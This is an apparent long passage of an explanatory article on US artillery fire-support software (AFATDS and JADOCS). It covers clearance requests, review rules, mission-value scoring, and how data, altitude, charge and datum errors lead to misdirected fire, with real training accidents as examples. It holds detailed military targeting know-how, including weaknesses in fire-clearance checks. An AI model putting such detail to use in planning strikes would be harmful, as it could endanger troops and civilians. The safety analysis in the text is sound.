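4. AFATDS sends a request to the Army's liaison team at the air headquarters, which coordinates with the staff running current air operations.
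5. The target appears on the liaison team's display with a handshake icon. The operator there selects the icon and approves or denies the request.
6. If the answer is yes, the mission goes digitally to the firing unit.

The corps operator's "OK" only sends the request to the liaison team, which can clear the missile through the corridor. Hughes added that in the best version of the system the corps cell would need no operator, and that the designers had planned AFATDS to work this way. The request would then go straight from the geometric test to the liaison team. A person would still approve the crossing, but nobody at the corps would have to look at the target first. A corps officer who did look might notice that the report was doubtful or that another launcher could avoid the corridor.

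Hughes also expected the question to eventually go directly into the air headquarters' own planning computers. The article describes a typical case rather than a real attack, and the first version of AFATDS had only just finished its initial operational test, with the 1st Cavalry Division. The article is therefore good evidence of what the designers wanted, but not of what units later did. Its scenario ends in either approval or denial and doesn't cover a liaison team that fails to reply.

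### Intervention points

A unit can come close to the arrangement Hughes wanted by changing its intervention points. Each headquarters sets these to stop chosen kinds of mission for a person to review while others pass through automatically.

Boatner lists eight groups of criteria for the rules that stop a mission. Seven cover the weapon, the munition, the type of target, the type of mission, its urgency, the part of the battlefield and the result of AFATDS's analysis. The eighth group, called filters, catches problems such as duplicate reports, targets that the commander has excluded and missions that need coordination. A rule can combine several criteria so that, for instance, a mission stops only if both its urgency and its value are low.

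Boatner's example is a brigade in which an observer sends a request to the battalion's fire support element.

| Place in the chain | What stops for a person | What passes untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion fire support element | "Deny", "Coordination Required" and mortar missions | Requests for any other weapon, which go to the brigade |
| Brigade fire support element | "Deny", "Coordination Required", and missions for rocket launchers, aircraft or naval guns | Cannon missions, which go to the artillery battalion as orders to fire |
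| Artillery battalion | "Deny" and cannon missions | No cannon mission |
| Firing unit | "Deny" | All other orders, which the unit carries out |

Suppose the observer reports the mortar in the orchard, AFATDS recommends howitzers and the buffer is 300 metres, so the geometric test finds no conflict. The request passes through the battalion and brigade fire support elements without anyone there having to act. It stops at the artillery battalion, where an operator approves it and sends the order to the guns. That operator is the first person after the observer who has to make a decision. With a 600-metre buffer, the same mission is in conflict and stops at the battalion fire support element as "Coordination Required". It stops again at the brigade element if the conflict is still open by then.

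When a mission has no conflicts, the two cells responsible for clearance no longer have to look at it, although AFATDS lets an operator open any mission that arrives. Protecting friendly troops and civilians then depends on the stored measures and the observer.

The example gives each type of weapon to one headquarters, so two staffs do not both approve the same mortar or air mission. Boatner allowed an exception for cannon. The brigade may also want to stop a cannon mission if the requesting unit lacks priority, and the artillery battalion may want to check one that uses scarce shells.

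Boatner warned against leaving the setting at "All" throughout the chain, because the artillery could not then respond quickly. The orchard mission would stop four times instead of once. Boatner's wording suggests that "All" was the default. This is cautious, since a unit that forgets to write its rules gets slow fires rather than unreviewed ones. But it also means that the people who have to notice dangerous missions must review routine ones too.

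Boatner thought that missions marked "Deny" should always stop for review at every fire support element and fire direction center, and that those marked "Coordination Required" should always stop at the fire support elements. He wanted the second rule because staffs could otherwise lose sight of missions awaiting coordination. This implies that AFATDS could send a request and leave the mission waiting without anyone at that headquarters noticing. The stop ensures that somebody knows a reply is due and can chase it. Reviewing "Deny" missions gives an officer the chance to rescue one that the program has rejected because of a bad setting, which matters most to an observer under attack.

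The 4th Infantry Division used both of these stops and added two more, one for urgent missions and one for less urgent missions, each at a specified mission value. During planning, its staff ran practice missions through AFATDS and set the thresholds based on the resulting values. Lieutenant General Griffin, who had commanded the division, wanted AFATDS to clear requests faster. He also told Field Artillery that the Army had to assess carefully when people must intervene in the decision to fire, to avoid hitting its own troops.

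### Mission values as filters

AFATDS gives every mission a mission value, a score from 0 to 100. This score determines which mission an operator should take first, which weapons the program will consider and, if the unit's rules use it, whether a person reviews the mission.

The score has four inputs: the type of target, whether the target is on a list prepared for firing on call, whether the requesting unit has priority, and whether the target lies in an area that the staff has marked as important. A unit can rank these inputs or give them weights. Boatner's sample screen gives 70 percent to the type of target, 20 percent to the unit's priority, 10 percent to the area and nothing to the on-call list. The mission value is then

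V = 0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1A,

where T, P and A are the scores for target type, priority and area. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Mission | T | P | A | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchard mortar, reported by a battalion with top priority | 40 | 100 | 0 | 48 |
| The same mortar, reported by a battalion without priority | 40 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| A rocket launcher in an important area, reported by a battalion without priority | 90 | 0 | 100 | 73 |

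One of Boatner's sample rules stops missions in the "As Acquired" class, which rank below "Immediate" ones, if their value is under 50. If all three missions are in that class, a person reviews both mortar missions, and the rocket launcher mission goes through automatically. If the staff raises the score for mortars by only three points, from 40 to 43, the first mission's value rises to 50.1 and nobody reviews it.

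Cutoffs instead limit which weapons a mission can use. Boatner's sample screen sets a minimum value of 10 for mortars, 20 for cannon, 30 for rockets and missiles, and 35 for aircraft and naval guns. The mortar mission with a value of 28 could therefore get mortars or cannon but not rockets or aircraft. A mission with a value of 8 would not qualify for any weapon, and AFATDS would presumably recommend denial.

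These filters save ammunition and staff time but are poor protection against accidents, because none of the four inputs shows how close the target is to friendly troops, aircraft or civilians. In the example, the rule sends the rocket launcher through without review because it is valuable, and would do so even if it stood in the middle of a town. Only a measure around the town, or a rule based on something other than value, would stop the mission. AFATDS allows such rules. For example, a unit could stop every mission in the "close" part of the battlefield, where its own soldiers are most likely to be.

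The scores also replaced an older way of marking urgency. Moran and Swayne, two officers writing in Field Artillery (2001), explained that earlier artillery programs ranked missions by message type. If a radar calculated that an enemy shell would land in a zone the staff had marked for special protection, it sent a type of message that put the enemy gun first in the queue. AFATDS ignored the message type and calculated a value from the target information. If a staff relied on the old radar zones and neglected the target scores, its most urgent missions could therefore wait behind others.

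Captains Molnar and Herzog reached a similar conclusion after months of training a brigade's staff at Fort Riley, Kansas. In Redleg Update, they wrote that the brigade's fire support officer and the artillery battalion's fire direction officer both need to understand the formula for mission value. One aim of their training was to have staffs accept AFATDS's recommendations instead of recalculating the mission at every level. Accepting them makes sense only if the settings behind them are right.

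### When the owner does not answer

Public accounts of AFATDS do not describe what happens to a clearance request that gets no reply. Hughes and Boatner mention no time limit, reminder or default answer. The software has changed since they wrote. According to the U.S. Army, AXS runs as an app on the government's Tactical Assault Kit software, so its prompts and defaults may differ from those of the 1990s version.

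The two services that use AFATDS have different doctrinal rules on silence. Under the Army manual that Lieutenant Colonel Proctor quoted in Redleg Update, "silence is not consent", whether a staff works by voice or by computer, so somebody has to actively clear the mission.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Coordination in the Ground Combat Element* (2001) allows two methods of clearing fires. Under positive clearance, the firing unit waits until the fire support coordination center, the Marine equivalent of the fire support element, tells it the mission is cleared or denied. The two spoken answers must sound different enough that nobody can confuse them. Under passive clearance, the firing unit assumes the mission is clear unless the center objects. Marines may use the passive method only when observers send their requests directly to the firing unit and the center checks them at the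 same time. According to the manual, the risk of this method is that the unit may fire a mission that nobody has coordinated.

The Marine rule accepts silence from the unit's own coordination center as clearance. The manual requires the requesting unit to get approval from the unit whose area contains the target, and suggests doing so ahead of time where possible. This early approval can make passive clearance suitable for targets inside a unit's own zone. The approving unit must tell the requester if circumstances change. Silence about a target that the owner has already approved is much better evidence of consent than silence after a new request.

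Under passive clearance, the center also has to object before the guns are ready. Major General Toney Stricklin, who commanded the Army's artillery school, announced in Field Artillery in 2001 that AFATDS would send requests to the guns first and clear them while the gunners prepared to fire. This saves time without weakening the check if the guns have to wait for a positive answer, but if silence counts as consent, faster preparation by the gunners leaves less time to object.

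AFATDS did treat silence as consent for one kind of request, the urgent request for air support. In Field Artillery, Major Alford Williams, who helped set the software's requirements, described how each headquarters received a copy as the request moved up the chain. If a headquarters had no objection, it did nothing and the request continued. If it objected, it sent "Denied", and the message went back to the requesting unit and forward to the air operations center. For air missions planned in advance, each headquarters reviewed its subordinates' lists before sending on a combined one. Treating silence as consent was less dangerous for urgent air requests than it would be for artillery, because the air operations center still had to act on the request before any aircraft attacked.

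A clearance request for artillery has no such later stage, so a designer has to choose whether silence counts as consent or refusal. The choice depends on p, the share of unanswered requests to which the owner would have objected. Let H be the harm from firing a mission that the owner would have stopped, and L the loss from holding back a safe one. The average loss per unanswered request is pH if silence counts as consent and (1 − p)L if it counts as refusal. Consent is the better rule only if p is below L/(L + H). If hitting friendly troops is 50 times as bad as losing a mission, p must be less than 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

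It is hard to be confident in a figure this low, because owners often go silent for reasons that also make the mission more dangerous. A company that is moving or under fire is slow to answer, and its last reported position is more likely to be wrong. Proctor observed that in brigades training in Louisiana, some AFATDS computers were out of contact at any given time, and those units may also have missed changes to the measures. A silent owner may also still be working on an answer. A battalion without an up-to-date record of its forward positions has to call its companies, and each company has to call its platoon leaders, before anyone can say "clear".

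Treating silence as refusal avoids most of these dangers and fits the Army's rule. But if a radio fails in the neighbouring battalion, the observer's company may remain under mortar fire while its supporting guns are loaded but not cleared to fire. Such a rule needs an exception for self-defence or a second way to reach the owner.

If the owner does not reply within a set time, the program could escalate the mission by alerting another officer at the owner's headquarters, prompting a voice call and then referring the mission to the commander above both units. That commander has the authority to decide but usually knows less than the owner about where the patrols are, so the decision may still be a guess. However, a named officer would be making it, knowing that the owner has not replied, whereas under a passive rule the guns fire without anyone noticing the lack of a reply.

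Any of the three policies works better if the program can distinguish a lost message from an unfinished check. The U.S. Marine Corps asks its coordination centers to acknowledge that they have heard a mission even under passive clearance, so that silence from a broken radio is not mistaken for agreement. An automatic digital receipt would be weaker, because it proves only that the message reached a computer. A designer could add a separate reply, sent by a person, to confirm that the owner has seen the request and is checking it. The time limit could also vary with the measure. For a no-fire area around a school, the program can wait for a definite answer, while for a target that the neighbouring battalion approved an hour earlier, it may only need to give the battalion a chance to object.

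## Keeping the data right

The system sends a clearance request to the headquarters that the database lists as a measure's owner, and the geometric test behind the request uses the lines and areas stored at the station. Both steps can work as designed and still let a dangerous mission through if somebody typed a wrong figure or an update never arrived.

### How a measure reaches every station

Suppose a patrol finds an unmapped clinic, and the brigade decides to put a no-fire area around it. After an officer with the necessary authority approves the area, an operator at the brigade's fire support element enters its shape, owner and times in force. The operator's station then sends the record to the other stations that test missions, from the division down to the fire direction centers. If each station keeps its own copy, the new area protects the clinic only from missions tested at stations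 that have received the record.

Small losses matter when there are many stations. If each message has a 98 percent chance of getting through, the chance that all of 20 stations receive an update is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so about one update in three would leave at least one station with an old map. Resending the message to any station that has not acknowledged it raises the figure to 99 percent, but only if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and a battery that missed the first because it is behind a hill will probably miss the second too.

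Deletions are harder to copy than additions. A station that was off the network when the brigade cancelled an area still has the area when it reconnects, and it may send the old record back to everyone else. To prevent this, the program has to keep a record of what it has deleted and give every change a version number, so that the newer version replaces the older one. An acknowledgement proves only that the record arrived, and the operator may still have filed it under tomorrow's plan instead of today's measures.

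As a simple safeguard, each station can calculate a short number, or fingerprint, from all the measures it has in force and exchange it with the other stations every minute or so. Stations with identical measures get identical numbers. If the numbers differ, the stations compare records and an operator learns of the problem before a mission depends on the data.

Settings need the same care and are easier to overlook because they do not appear on the map. If one station has a buffer distance of 300 metres and another has 600, the orchard mission passes at the first station and raises two conflicts at the second. The program can't copy every setting to every station, because some, such as intervention points, are supposed to differ between headquarters. A unit therefore needs a list of the settings that must match, such as buffer distances and the record of which unit each observer supports.

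NGC2 instead has applications draw on shared data. The 4th Infantry Division fired precision missions through it at Fort Carson, Colorado, in a September 2025 exercise called Ivy Sting 1, according to Rogers. A shared record removes most stale copies as long as the network works. But a wrong entry reaches every user at once, and no station has a different version that might reveal the error. Units that lose contact still need a local copy, which starts to go out of date as soon as the link fails.

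### Errors in a stored measure

A bad record can make the test too strict or too lax, depending on the type of measure. The table compares a restrictive measure, a no-fire area around a school, with permissive ones.

| Error in the record | No-fire area around a school | Coordinated fire line or free-fire area |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, or expired too early | The mission passes wrongly | The program sends a needless request |
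| Left in force too long | The program sends a needless request | The mission passes wrongly |
| Duplicate with an old shape | The program may send needless requests, possibly to two owners | The mission passes wrongly if the program accepts either copy |
| Wrong owner | The request goes to a headquarters that cannot judge it | The request goes to a headquarters that cannot judge it |

Staffs are much more likely to hear about needless requests than about missions that wrongly passed. An officer who has to answer a request about a school that closed last week will complain, and somebody will remove the area from the database. Nobody complains about a wrongly passed mission until the shells land, and perhaps not even then if they land in an empty field. A staff that corrects its database only in response to complaints will gradually make it more permissive.

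Duplicates usually arise by accident. Two headquarters learn about the same school, and one draws a circle around it with a radius of 200 metres while the other uses 500. A mission 400 metres from the school then conflicts with the larger circle but not the smaller one. If the first headquarters cancels its circle, it may believe that the school is no longer protected, although the second circle is still in force. With duplicate coordinated fire lines, the designer has to decide which line counts. The cautious rule is to report a conflict if the target is short of either line.

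Recording the wrong owner does the most damage for a zone of responsibility, because fire into the observer's own zone needs no clearance request. If a clerk records the neighbouring battalion's zone as belonging to the observer's battalion, the test passes every mission into that zone without a clearance request. If the clerk instead enters a battalion that left the area last month, the program finds the conflict but sends the request to a headquarters that will never reply.

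Time zones cause an error that is harder to notice. Military messages normally use Greenwich time, which is two hours behind local time in a Polish summer. If an aid convoy will use a road from 1400 to 1600 local time and an operator enters those times without converting them, the no-fire area takes effect at 1600 local time, just as the convoy leaves, and lasts until 1800. The area's shape, type and owner are all correct, so it looks right to anyone who checks it on the map.

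### Ten minutes behind a moving column

An update can be correct and complete but still arrive too late. For example, an armoured column is advancing at 20 kilometres an hour toward a coordinated fire line, beyond which artillery may fire without further ground coordination. The staff moves the line forward when the head of the column is 1 kilometre short of it. One fire direction centre receives the change ten minutes late, and in that time the column moves 3.3 kilometres.

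The head of the column is now 2.3 kilometres beyond the old line, but the center's map still shows that ground as open to fire. If a drone operator mistakes the leading vehicles for the enemy, the mission passes the test. A 300-metre buffer makes no difference because the target is much farther than that beyond the old line. A check against live position reports from the vehicles might catch the mistake, but those reports will also be late if they travel over the same failing network.

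The staff can avoid the problem by moving the line before the column needs it. To tolerate a delay t when the column moves at speed v, the line has to be at least vt + b ahead of the leading vehicle, where b is the buffer distance. That is 3.6 kilometres for a ten-minute delay and 10.3 kilometres for half an hour. However, any enemy between the column and the line is then harder to attack, since every mission there needs the agreement of the unit that owns the ground. Alternatively, the column can wait at the old line until every firing unit has confirmed the new one, which takes time but lets the staff keep the line close.

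### A wrong target can pass its own test

Even a perfect set of measures protects people only if the mission details are correct. The program uses the target location from the observer's report both for the geometric test and to calculate where to point the guns. An error in the report affects both in the same way, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

With a 600-metre buffer, the orchard mission conflicts with both the neighbouring battalion's zone and the no-fire area around the school. If somebody enters 345 instead of 354 in the grid reference, the recorded target moves 900 metres west, to a point 1,300 metres from the boundary and 649 metres from the no-fire area. Both distances exceed the buffer, so the program reports no conflict. The mission may then reach the guns without anyone reviewing it, when the correct grid reference would have stopped it for review by two headquarters.

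The shells will land near the wrong point, and the test has correctly found no measure within 600 metres of it. If the school had been there, the test would have caught the mission. But if the observer's own company is there, with no measure around it, the test has nothing to compare the target with. The test therefore catches a typing error only by luck, when the error moves the target onto something that a staff has already protected.

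Better checks use information that does not come from the grid reference. If an observer reports a bearing and a distance to the target, the program can calculate the target's location a second way, as long as it has the observer's position. If the two locations differ by 900 metres, at least one is wrong. A drone camera or a second observer can also provide a location to compare. Reading the grid reference back over the radio catches mishearing and typing errors, but not errors the observer made before sending it.

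This last kind of error occurred in an air strike in Afghanistan in December 2001. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that an analysis traced the deaths of three American soldiers and a number of Afghan allies to a mistake made with a satellite-navigation receiver by an Air Force combat controller on the front line. A few minutes before the error, the controller had used the receiver to work out a target's location in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets. The controller then recalculated the position in decimal fractions of a degree.

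Switching between these formats is itself risky. A latitude of 34 degrees 6 minutes is 34.10 in decimal degrees, because a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. Someone who types 34.06 places the target 4.4 kilometres too far south. The wrong figure looks plausible because it has the right number of digits and the position is in the same district. A program can prevent the mix-up by providing a separate box for each part of the position, or by showing the result on a map beside the observer's own position before accepting it.

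### Altitude

An error in the target's height has a different effect, because the shell no longer lands at the point that the program tested. Gunnery calculations start from a set of standard conditions and then correct for how the real ones differ. In the U.S. Marine Corps gunnery manual, *MCWP 3-16.4*, the standard conditions include still air at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, propellant at 70 degrees, and a gun and target at the same altitude. If the target is higher or lower than the gun, the program has to correct the barrel's elevation.

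Suppose the operator enters a target altitude that is 200 metres too low. The program then aims at a point 200 metres underground, directly below the real target. The shell descends toward that point and hits the real ground before it gets there. If h is the error in altitude and w is the angle of fall, the angle at which the shell comes down, the distance by which it falls short on level ground is approximately

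d = h / tan(w).

If the operator had entered an altitude 200 metres too high and the angle of fall was 20 degrees, the shell would have landed too far by a distance d of 200 / 0.364, or about 550 metres. The same altitude error causes a much smaller miss when the shell falls more steeply.

| Angle of fall | Distance short if the target altitude is 200 m too low |
|---|---|
| 10° | 1,130 m |
| 20° | 550 m |
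| 30° | 350 m |
| 45° | 200 m |
| 60° | 115 m |

This calculation depends only on the difference in height between gun and target. If both altitudes are 200 metres too low, the errors nearly cancel, so a unit may not notice them until it corrects only one.

Suppose the guns firing at the orchard are to its north-west, so the school lies directly under the shells' path, 671 metres before the mortar. With a 300-metre buffer, the test on the ground finds no conflict. But a shell that falls 550 metres short lands 121 metres from the centre of the no-fire area, well inside its 200-metre radius. The test measured the distance from the school to the mortar correctly, but the buffer was too small to cover an error of 550 metres.

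Altitude errors are among the easier ones to catch, because a program with a terrain model can look up the ground's height at the target's grid reference and compare it with the figure the operator entered. A difference of 200 metres on gentle ground should stop the mission. The terrain model can't correct a wrong grid reference, however, because it returns the height of whatever location is entered.

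### Fort Drum, March 2002

At 7:20 a.m. on 20 March 2002, two artillery shells exploded near the mess tent of soldiers from the 110th Military Intelligence Battalion as they ate breakfast, according to Associated Press' *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002). The soldiers were at a field site at Fort Drum, an Army post in northern New York. The shells came from a howitzer in one of the post's two annual live-fire exercises.

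Private First Class William Hamm died in the accident, and Staff Sergeant Eric Hall died in hospital that night. Thirteen others were wounded. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* (2002) reported that the high-explosive shells landed about a mile and a half (2.4 kilometres) short of their target.

A longer wire report, the Associated Press's *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*, adds that the shells were 105 mm rounds fired from about three miles away. The soldiers were about 200 yards outside the edge of the target area, which covered 90 square miles. A division spokesman said the soldiers would have had almost no warning. The Army sent investigators from Fort Rucker, Alabama, home of its safety center.

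That December, the U.S. Army Safety Center published a short account in *Countermeasure*, its monthly bulletin on accident prevention. The account does not name Fort Drum, but it describes a 105 mm artillery accident in the same fiscal year in which a round landed short, killing two soldiers and injuring 13. The unit was on a calibration mission, in which gunners fire a howitzer to measure how fast its shells leave the barrel, and it did not follow established firing procedures. The safety center blamed poor supervision, too few trained and qualified soldiers for the mission, and inadequate planning that resulted from fatigue and inexperience.

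The account does not mention AFATDS or the target's altitude, and it does not specify which procedure the unit failed to follow. It contains no evidence that software or a default altitude caused the accident, but it is only a few sentences long and cannot rule out a data entry error.

A target altitude left at zero could have contributed to the error at Fort Drum, but it probably would not have produced the whole error alone. Fort Drum's airfield is roughly 200 metres above sea level, so a zero altitude would be about 200 metres too low for ground at that height. With an angle of fall of 20 degrees, the shells would have landed 550 metres short, less than a quarter of the actual 2.4 kilometres. At that angle, landing 2.4 kilometres short would require an altitude error of about 880 metres. An error of 200 metres would be enough only if the last 2.4 kilometres of the shells' path sloped at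 less than 5 degrees on average, which requires a very flat shot. The public accounts do not give the propellant charge or the elevation of the barrel.

Whatever the mistake was, a geometric test on the intended target would not have revealed it, because the mess tent lay outside even the 2,000-metre buffer that the 4th Infantry Division used for rockets. Checks made after the calculation are better suited to this kind of accident. On American training ranges, units work out in advance the lowest and highest barrel elevations that keep shells inside the target area, and somebody compares each gun's setting with those limits before it fires. A second person or computer can also calculate the firing data separately. Both checks depend on the people whom the safety center found to be tired, inexperienced and too few.

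### Defaults

A default is a value that the program uses when nobody enters one. Some defaults are harmless, such as the units a screen uses for distance. A default altitude of zero would be dangerous because zero is also a real altitude, so neither the program nor a later reader could distinguish the default from a value an operator entered. It is safer to leave the field blank and block the mission until somebody fills it in, although this delays urgent missions and a hurried operator may type zero anyway.

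The best default for altitude is the height from the terrain model, labelled with its source. An observer who has measured the height can replace it, and the program can prompt for confirmation if the two differ by more than a set amount. Buffer distances and target scores should have similar labels. An officer who sees "300 m, factory setting" can tell that no commander has approved the figure.

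Screen design affects how often such errors occur. Pam Savage-Knepshield, a human factors engineer who works on AFATDS, told the U.S. Army that the system's users must process a lot of information very quickly, and that a simpler system would leave them less to remember about how to operate it. Artillery soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tried the upgraded software in a usability test at Fort Drum in July 2024, to see how smoothly and quickly they could use it. If operators finish faster because the program has filled in more fields, such a test should also count how many of the wrong values they notice.

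### Guns, ammunition and tracing an error

Errors at the gun, like errors in altitude, send the shell somewhere other than the point the program tested. If the database places a gun 100 metres east of its true position, the program calculates the bearing and distance from the wrong starting point, and every shell lands about 100 metres west of the target. The miss caused by an error in direction grows with range. Artillery crews measure angles in mils, and American crews divide a full circle into 6,400 of them. At 15 kilometres, an error of one mil moves the shell about 15 metres sideways, and misreading a dial by 100 mils moves it almost 1.5 kilometres.

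Ammunition mainly affects range. Without air resistance, range increases with the square of the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, so a 1 percent error in speed causes a 2 percent error in range. At 15 kilometres, that is 300 metres, equal to the recommended buffer. Worn barrels, cold propellant and differences between batches can change the speed slightly, and loading the wrong charge changes it much more.

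A charge error killed four people at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, on 27 September 1989. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) reports that an overcharged round from a distant training area struck a battery of trainees. Three trainees died, a drill sergeant died later, and about two dozen soldiers were injured. *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma* (Deseret News) reports that the shell overshot its target by half a mile and hit 10 to 15 feet behind the soldiers, who had lined up to leave a rifle range.

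A program that receives only the ordered charge cannot detect that a crew has loaded a different one. A second crew member can catch the error by checking the charge before it goes into the barrel and counting the propellant left over. A small radar on the gun can also reveal the error by measuring the shell's speed as it leaves the barrel, but only in time to protect people from the next shell.

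When shells miss, the pattern of impacts helps a battalion trace the error. American artillery battalions commonly have three batteries of six guns. If one gun's shells land away from the others, the likely cause is that gun's settings, barrel or ammunition. If one battery's shells are all off in the same direction, its recorded position or reference direction is probably wrong. If all 18 guns miss by the same amount, the error is probably in something they share, such as the target's location or the weather data. This method works only if every gun, radar and observer measures position and direction from the same reference, which artillery soldiers call common grid. In the title of a 2003 article in Field Artillery, Marine Chief Warrant Officer Xavier Herrera called common grid "the bottom line" for accurate massed fires.

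Small errors add up even when nobody blunders. If they are independent, some cancel, and the typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The invented figures below are for a shot at 15 kilometres.

| Source of error | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Target location | 50 m |
| Gun position | 10 m |
| Direction, 2 mils | 29 m |
| Shell speed, 0.5 percent | 150 m |
| Weather data | 100 m |
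| All five together | 190 m |

Measuring the gun's position perfectly would reduce the total by less than a metre, while measuring the shell's speed perfectly would reduce it to 116 metres. A battalion that wants to shrink its buffers should therefore start with its largest errors, which may not be the ones its survey teams know best. The square-root rule gives only a typical figure. If all five errors are in the same direction, they add up to about 340 metres, and the shell lands outside a 300-metre buffer even though every soldier worked to the usual standard.

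### Missions from allied systems

Passing a mission between national systems can introduce another error if the systems use different datums. A datum is the model of the Earth's shape and position on which a map is based, and a grid reference identifies a precise location only if the datum is known. American and NATO forces normally use WGS-84, while Britain's civil maps use OSGB36. The same latitude and longitude can mark points roughly 100 metres apart in the two, and both positions look normal on a screen.

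The harm from this error depends on which records contain it. If a British headquarters sends both a target and a no-fire area in the wrong datum, both shift the same way and the test measures the distance between them correctly, but the shells land 100 metres from the enemy. If only the target is wrong, the distance is wrong too. A target that should be 350 metres from a no-fire area may appear to be 450 metres away or only 250, so the test could wrongly pass or fail the mission, depending on the direction of the shift.

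Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick-Reference (AXS/ASCA/CDS)*, from October 2025, sets out a procedure for catching such errors. It takes the form of a laminated card that belongs to a character named Márquez, so it illustrates good practice but is not doctrine. The card covers missions that pass from TOPAZ, Poland's artillery software, and Bowman, the British Army's communications system, into AFATDS through the allied protocol. Its main steps are:

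1. The operators announce the datum on the first radio call.
2. If a mission arrives in OSGB36 or another national grid, the operator stops and converts it to WGS-84, then checks two points against a paper map.
3. A soldier flies a pocket-sized drone to the coordinates. One blink means that they are within 50 metres, and two blinks mean "no-go".
4. The AFATDS operator looks at a coloured banner. Green allows the mission to proceed, amber means converting the grid again, and red means rejecting it and reading the grid aloud by radio.

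The paper map and the drone are the strongest parts of the procedure because neither relies on the label that came with the message. The banner is weaker because a program that reads only the label will show green even if the sending system has labelled an OSGB36 position as WGS-84. The drone check can also fail if the operator relies on the blink and does not look at what is beneath the drone, since a drone sent to the wrong coordinates will still hover over them.

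The card contains an error that shows how easily such mistakes go unnoticed. It gives the precision of an eight-digit grid reference as 100 metres and a ten-digit one as 10 metres, but the correct figures are 10 metres and 1 metre. A six-digit reference identifies a 100-metre square, and if the program aims at the square's south-west corner, the real target may be up to 141 metres away. The card's advice to require at least eight digits is still sound, but a reader who trusted its figures would allow for an error ten times too large.

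Two other steps on the card involve a trade-off. The gateway between the national networks removes free text, which keeps secrets from crossing and stops AFATDS from rejecting messages it can't read. But it would also remove a remark such as "our patrol is behind the wall", which has no field of its own. If a mission waits more than 60 seconds in the queue, the AXS operator stores it and tries again later, but matches its number with the AFATDS mission only after the strike. If both copies get through, the staff might not discover the duplicate until the guns have fired twice. Matching the numbers before firing would prevent this, and an expiry time on the request would stop an old target from coming back.

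If the link fails, operators following the card switch to voice and state the datum and precision before the grid. Before firing, they must also have positive identification of the target and check with the neighbouring unit, by runner if necessary. If shells land more than 100 metres from the intended point, the staff stops accepting allied missions through the gateway and returns to voice and paper until it has found the cause. These steps protect the target's coordinates, but the neighbour's lines and areas need a similar exchange, because an allied battalion whose zone never reached AFATDS will not receive a clearance request.

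A check is independent only if it starts from something other than the entry it verifies. The table shows how this rule applies to the errors above.

| Error | Does the geometric test catch it? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A no-fire area is missing at one station | No | Stations compare fingerprints of their measures |
| A no-fire area is missing everywhere | No | The staff compares the database with written orders and patrol reports |
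| A measure has the wrong times | No | The owner reviews a list of starts and expiries in local time |
| A zone has the wrong owner | No, if the zone appears to be the observer's own | Each battalion confirms the zones listed under its name |
| A line moves, but the update is late | No | Firing units confirm the new line before the column crosses the old one |
| The target is in the wrong place | Only if the wrong place touches a measure | The observer's bearing and distance, or a second sensor |
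| The target's altitude is wrong | No | A terrain model |
| The gun's position or direction is wrong | Rarely | A separate survey of the gun's position and direction |
| The crew loads the wrong charge | No | A second crew member checks the charge and the leftover propellant |
| The mission uses the wrong datum | Only by chance | Both systems plot the same known landmark |
| The same mission arrives twice | No | The staff matches mission numbers before firing |

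## Clearing fires between services with JADOCS

AFATDS sends a clearance request to the owner of the coordination measure that the fire mission conflicts with. This works for a target near a battalion boundary, but less well for an enemy missile launcher 50 kilometres behind the front. An air headquarters may have jets on the way, a ship may have cruise missiles ready and special forces may be watching nearby, but none of them necessarily owns a measure there. JADOCS lets the headquarters of all these forces see the same target, offer weapons or raise objections, and record what they have agreed.

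### Managers, statuses and the shared map

JADOCS is built around managers, which are shared tables that list targets or missions. According to the student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, JADOCS has more than 67 tools and managers. One joint manager lists the time-sensitive targets that concern the whole force. Each component, such as the land or air forces, typically has its own manager. Other managers cover tasks such as surveillance and recovering missing personnel.

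Christopher Thompson, a retired warrant officer who had worked with both JADOCS and AFATDS, described the routine in the Army magazine Fires (2018). The headquarters involved in a mission keep updating the mission's details and status, including the estimated and actual times on target, so the joint staff can follow progress without telephoning each one. A component can run its own manager without affecting anyone else's.

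JADOCS combines the tables with a map that draws on many other systems:

- AFATDS exchanges fire missions and coordination measures with it.
- The Air Force's planning system provides the air tasking order, which lists the day's air missions, and the airspace control order.
- An air defence link provides live aircraft tracks.
- A national intelligence database provides the no-strike and restricted target lists.

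Army headquarters at brigade level and above use JADOCS. The Navy has it in operations centers and on aircraft carriers and large amphibious ships, and the Air Force has it in its air operations centers.

### One target from sensor to launcher

Chief Warrant Officer Adam Connolly, the 4th Infantry Division's field artillery intelligence officer, explained in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2021) how the division's staff handled targets in a simulated large-scale battle. Suppose that a drone finds the missile launcher in a quarry, 400 metres from a clinic. Under the division's procedure, the target goes through these steps:

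1. An intelligence operator writes a target message and sends it to the artillery intelligence officer's JADOCS.
2. The officer checks that the quarry is beyond the coordinated fire line and short of the fire support coordination line. If it is farther out or across a boundary, the officer marks it "coordination required" and follows a separate drill.
3. The officer looks at the "conflict" column in the manager. Red means that there is at least one conflict, and a separate tab lists them all.
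4. The officer leaves most conflicts with lines and corridors to the joint air-ground integration center, but examines any conflict with the no-strike list. JADOCS shows the distance from the target to the clinic.
5. If the clinic is within a distance that the staff set in advance, or the officer has other concerns about civilian harm, the officer warns the center's chief. The chief checks who has the delegated authority to decide, and may deny the mission however well the officer has prepared it.
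6. If the decision is to attack, the staff posts the clinic's details and the target number in a chat room that every workstation can see. AFATDS then handles the final clearance and the orders to the artillery.

The mission therefore goes through two sets of checks, but both start from the same target message. Connolly found that JADOCS misread these messages, rounding ten-digit grid references to eight digits, so 12354 09876 became 12350 09880. That moves the target by less than 6 metres, which hardly matters for an unguided shell but could matter for a guided one aimed at a particular building. In one case, the logs showed that the rounded grid went to AFATDS and the artillery fired on it.

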